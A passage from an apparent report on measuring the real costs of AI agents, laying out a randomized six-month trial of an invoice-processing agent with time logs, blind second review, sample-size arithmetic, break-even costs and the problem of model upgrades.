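A trial of invoice processing could measure all the terms. Suppose the larger company in the invoice example, with 20,000 invoices a year, runs one for six months. As each invoice arrives, a computer randomly assigns it either to a clerk working alone or to the agent, whose work a clerk then reviews. The computer has to assign each invoice before anyone sees it. Otherwise clerks could hold back certain work, as developers did in METR's follow-up trial.

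Everyone who spends time on the system logs it, including IT staff, lawyers, managers and outside consultants.

| Time log | What it includes | Term in the cost condition |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Cleaning supplier records, connecting the ledger, getting approval, training clerks | I |
| Review | The time from opening the agent's output to accepting or rejecting it | R |
| Repair | Correcting or redoing outputs, and dealing with errors that surface later | (1−w)H and L |
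| Upkeep | Watching totals, covering outages, changing rules, testing new models | U |

The clerks working alone keep the same logs, because they also need training, make mistakes and have their work checked. Software should record when each activity starts and stops, because people can misjudge their own time, as the developers in METR's study did. The logs should include dates as well as hours. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) warns that companies often budget for AI licences before they budget for people to check the output, so work piles up at the review stage. If the agent prepares 40 invoices a day and the reviewer has time for 30, 50 will be waiting by the end of the first five-day week.

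A second clerk processes a sample from both groups, without seeing the first result, to find the errors that reviewers miss. This sample has to be much larger than the one needed to compare costs. If the cost per invoice has a standard deviation of $6, about 140 invoices in each group give an 80% chance of detecting a $2 difference. The company needs about 2,300 in each group for the same chance of distinguishing a 1% error rate from a 2% rate, and six months of invoices provide 5,000.

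*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) recommends comparing work done by people, work done entirely by agents, and work in which agents call on people selectively. The invoice trial can estimate all three with only two groups. Because a clerk reviews every output, researchers can later calculate what would have happened if the company had accepted the agent's most confident results unchecked, as Chatrath and colleagues do with their saved verdicts. But researchers can't learn from this calculation how clerks would behave if they saw only doubtful invoices. Clerks might become more alert, or they might get worse at recognizing a normal invoice.

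The company should publish fixed costs and costs per invoice separately. In the invoice example, integration and upkeep come to $42,000 a year over five years, and everything else costs $1.90 per invoice, compared with $6 for a clerk. A company with similar costs can then work out that AI is cheaper if it processes more than about 10,200 invoices a year. The single figure of $4.00 per invoice would be correct only for a company that processes 20,000 a year.

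Six months is long enough to include several monthly account closings and one planned change of model, and to see whether early gains fade, as they did in the open-source projects that adopted Cursor. But it may not include a tax change or a major software update, so the company could keep the upkeep log for another year or two after random assignment ends, at very little cost.

### What the trial would cost and how long it would stay useful

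The second clerk's work on 4,600 invoices would cost $27,600 at $6 each. A half-time researcher for nine months might cost another $50,000. The total of $77,600 is more than the company would save with AI in a year, which is $52,000 before integration costs, so the company has little reason to run the trial for its own benefit. An industry association or public funder might have more reason to, because thousands of companies process invoices.

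Benchmarks are far cheaper. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the cost of 242 benchmark runs on a public leaderboard at about $46,000, or $190 a run. Each run covers a whole set of tasks. A laboratory could evaluate about 400 combinations of agent and benchmark for the price of the invoice trial. This helps explain why success rates and run costs are much easier to find than upkeep figures.

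The trial would also provide little evidence about other companies, because it would include only one integration. Adding to its 10,000 invoices wouldn't change that. Suppose integration costs average $60,000 across companies, with a standard deviation also of $60,000. A study of ten companies would estimate the average with a standard error of about $19,000. Reducing that to $6,000 would take 100 companies. Researchers could learn more from a small sample by choosing companies that differ in accounting software and record quality, then reporting the hours spent on each integration step.

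New models will probably appear before the trial ends. If the company keeps the original model throughout, the comparison will be easy to interpret but out of date. If it upgrades, it has to record which version handled each invoice. Salman and colleagues had scores for the same 23 tasks in two datasets, which differed on eight tasks for one system and ten for the other. They couldn't tell from their records whether the agents had behaved differently or been graded differently.

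Researchers could cheaply repeat part of the trial on the saved invoices. At 10 cents each, running a new model on the agent's 5,000 invoices would cost $500, and the second clerk's results would serve as an answer key for 2,300 of them. The rerun would update the run cost and give a good estimate of the new acceptance rate. To measure review time, researchers would need clerks to check a new sample of perhaps a few hundred invoices, because clerks may read a better model's work faster or less carefully. To find out whether the new model makes integration cheaper, they would have to install it at a company that hasn't yet connected an agent to its accounts, and log the hours again.
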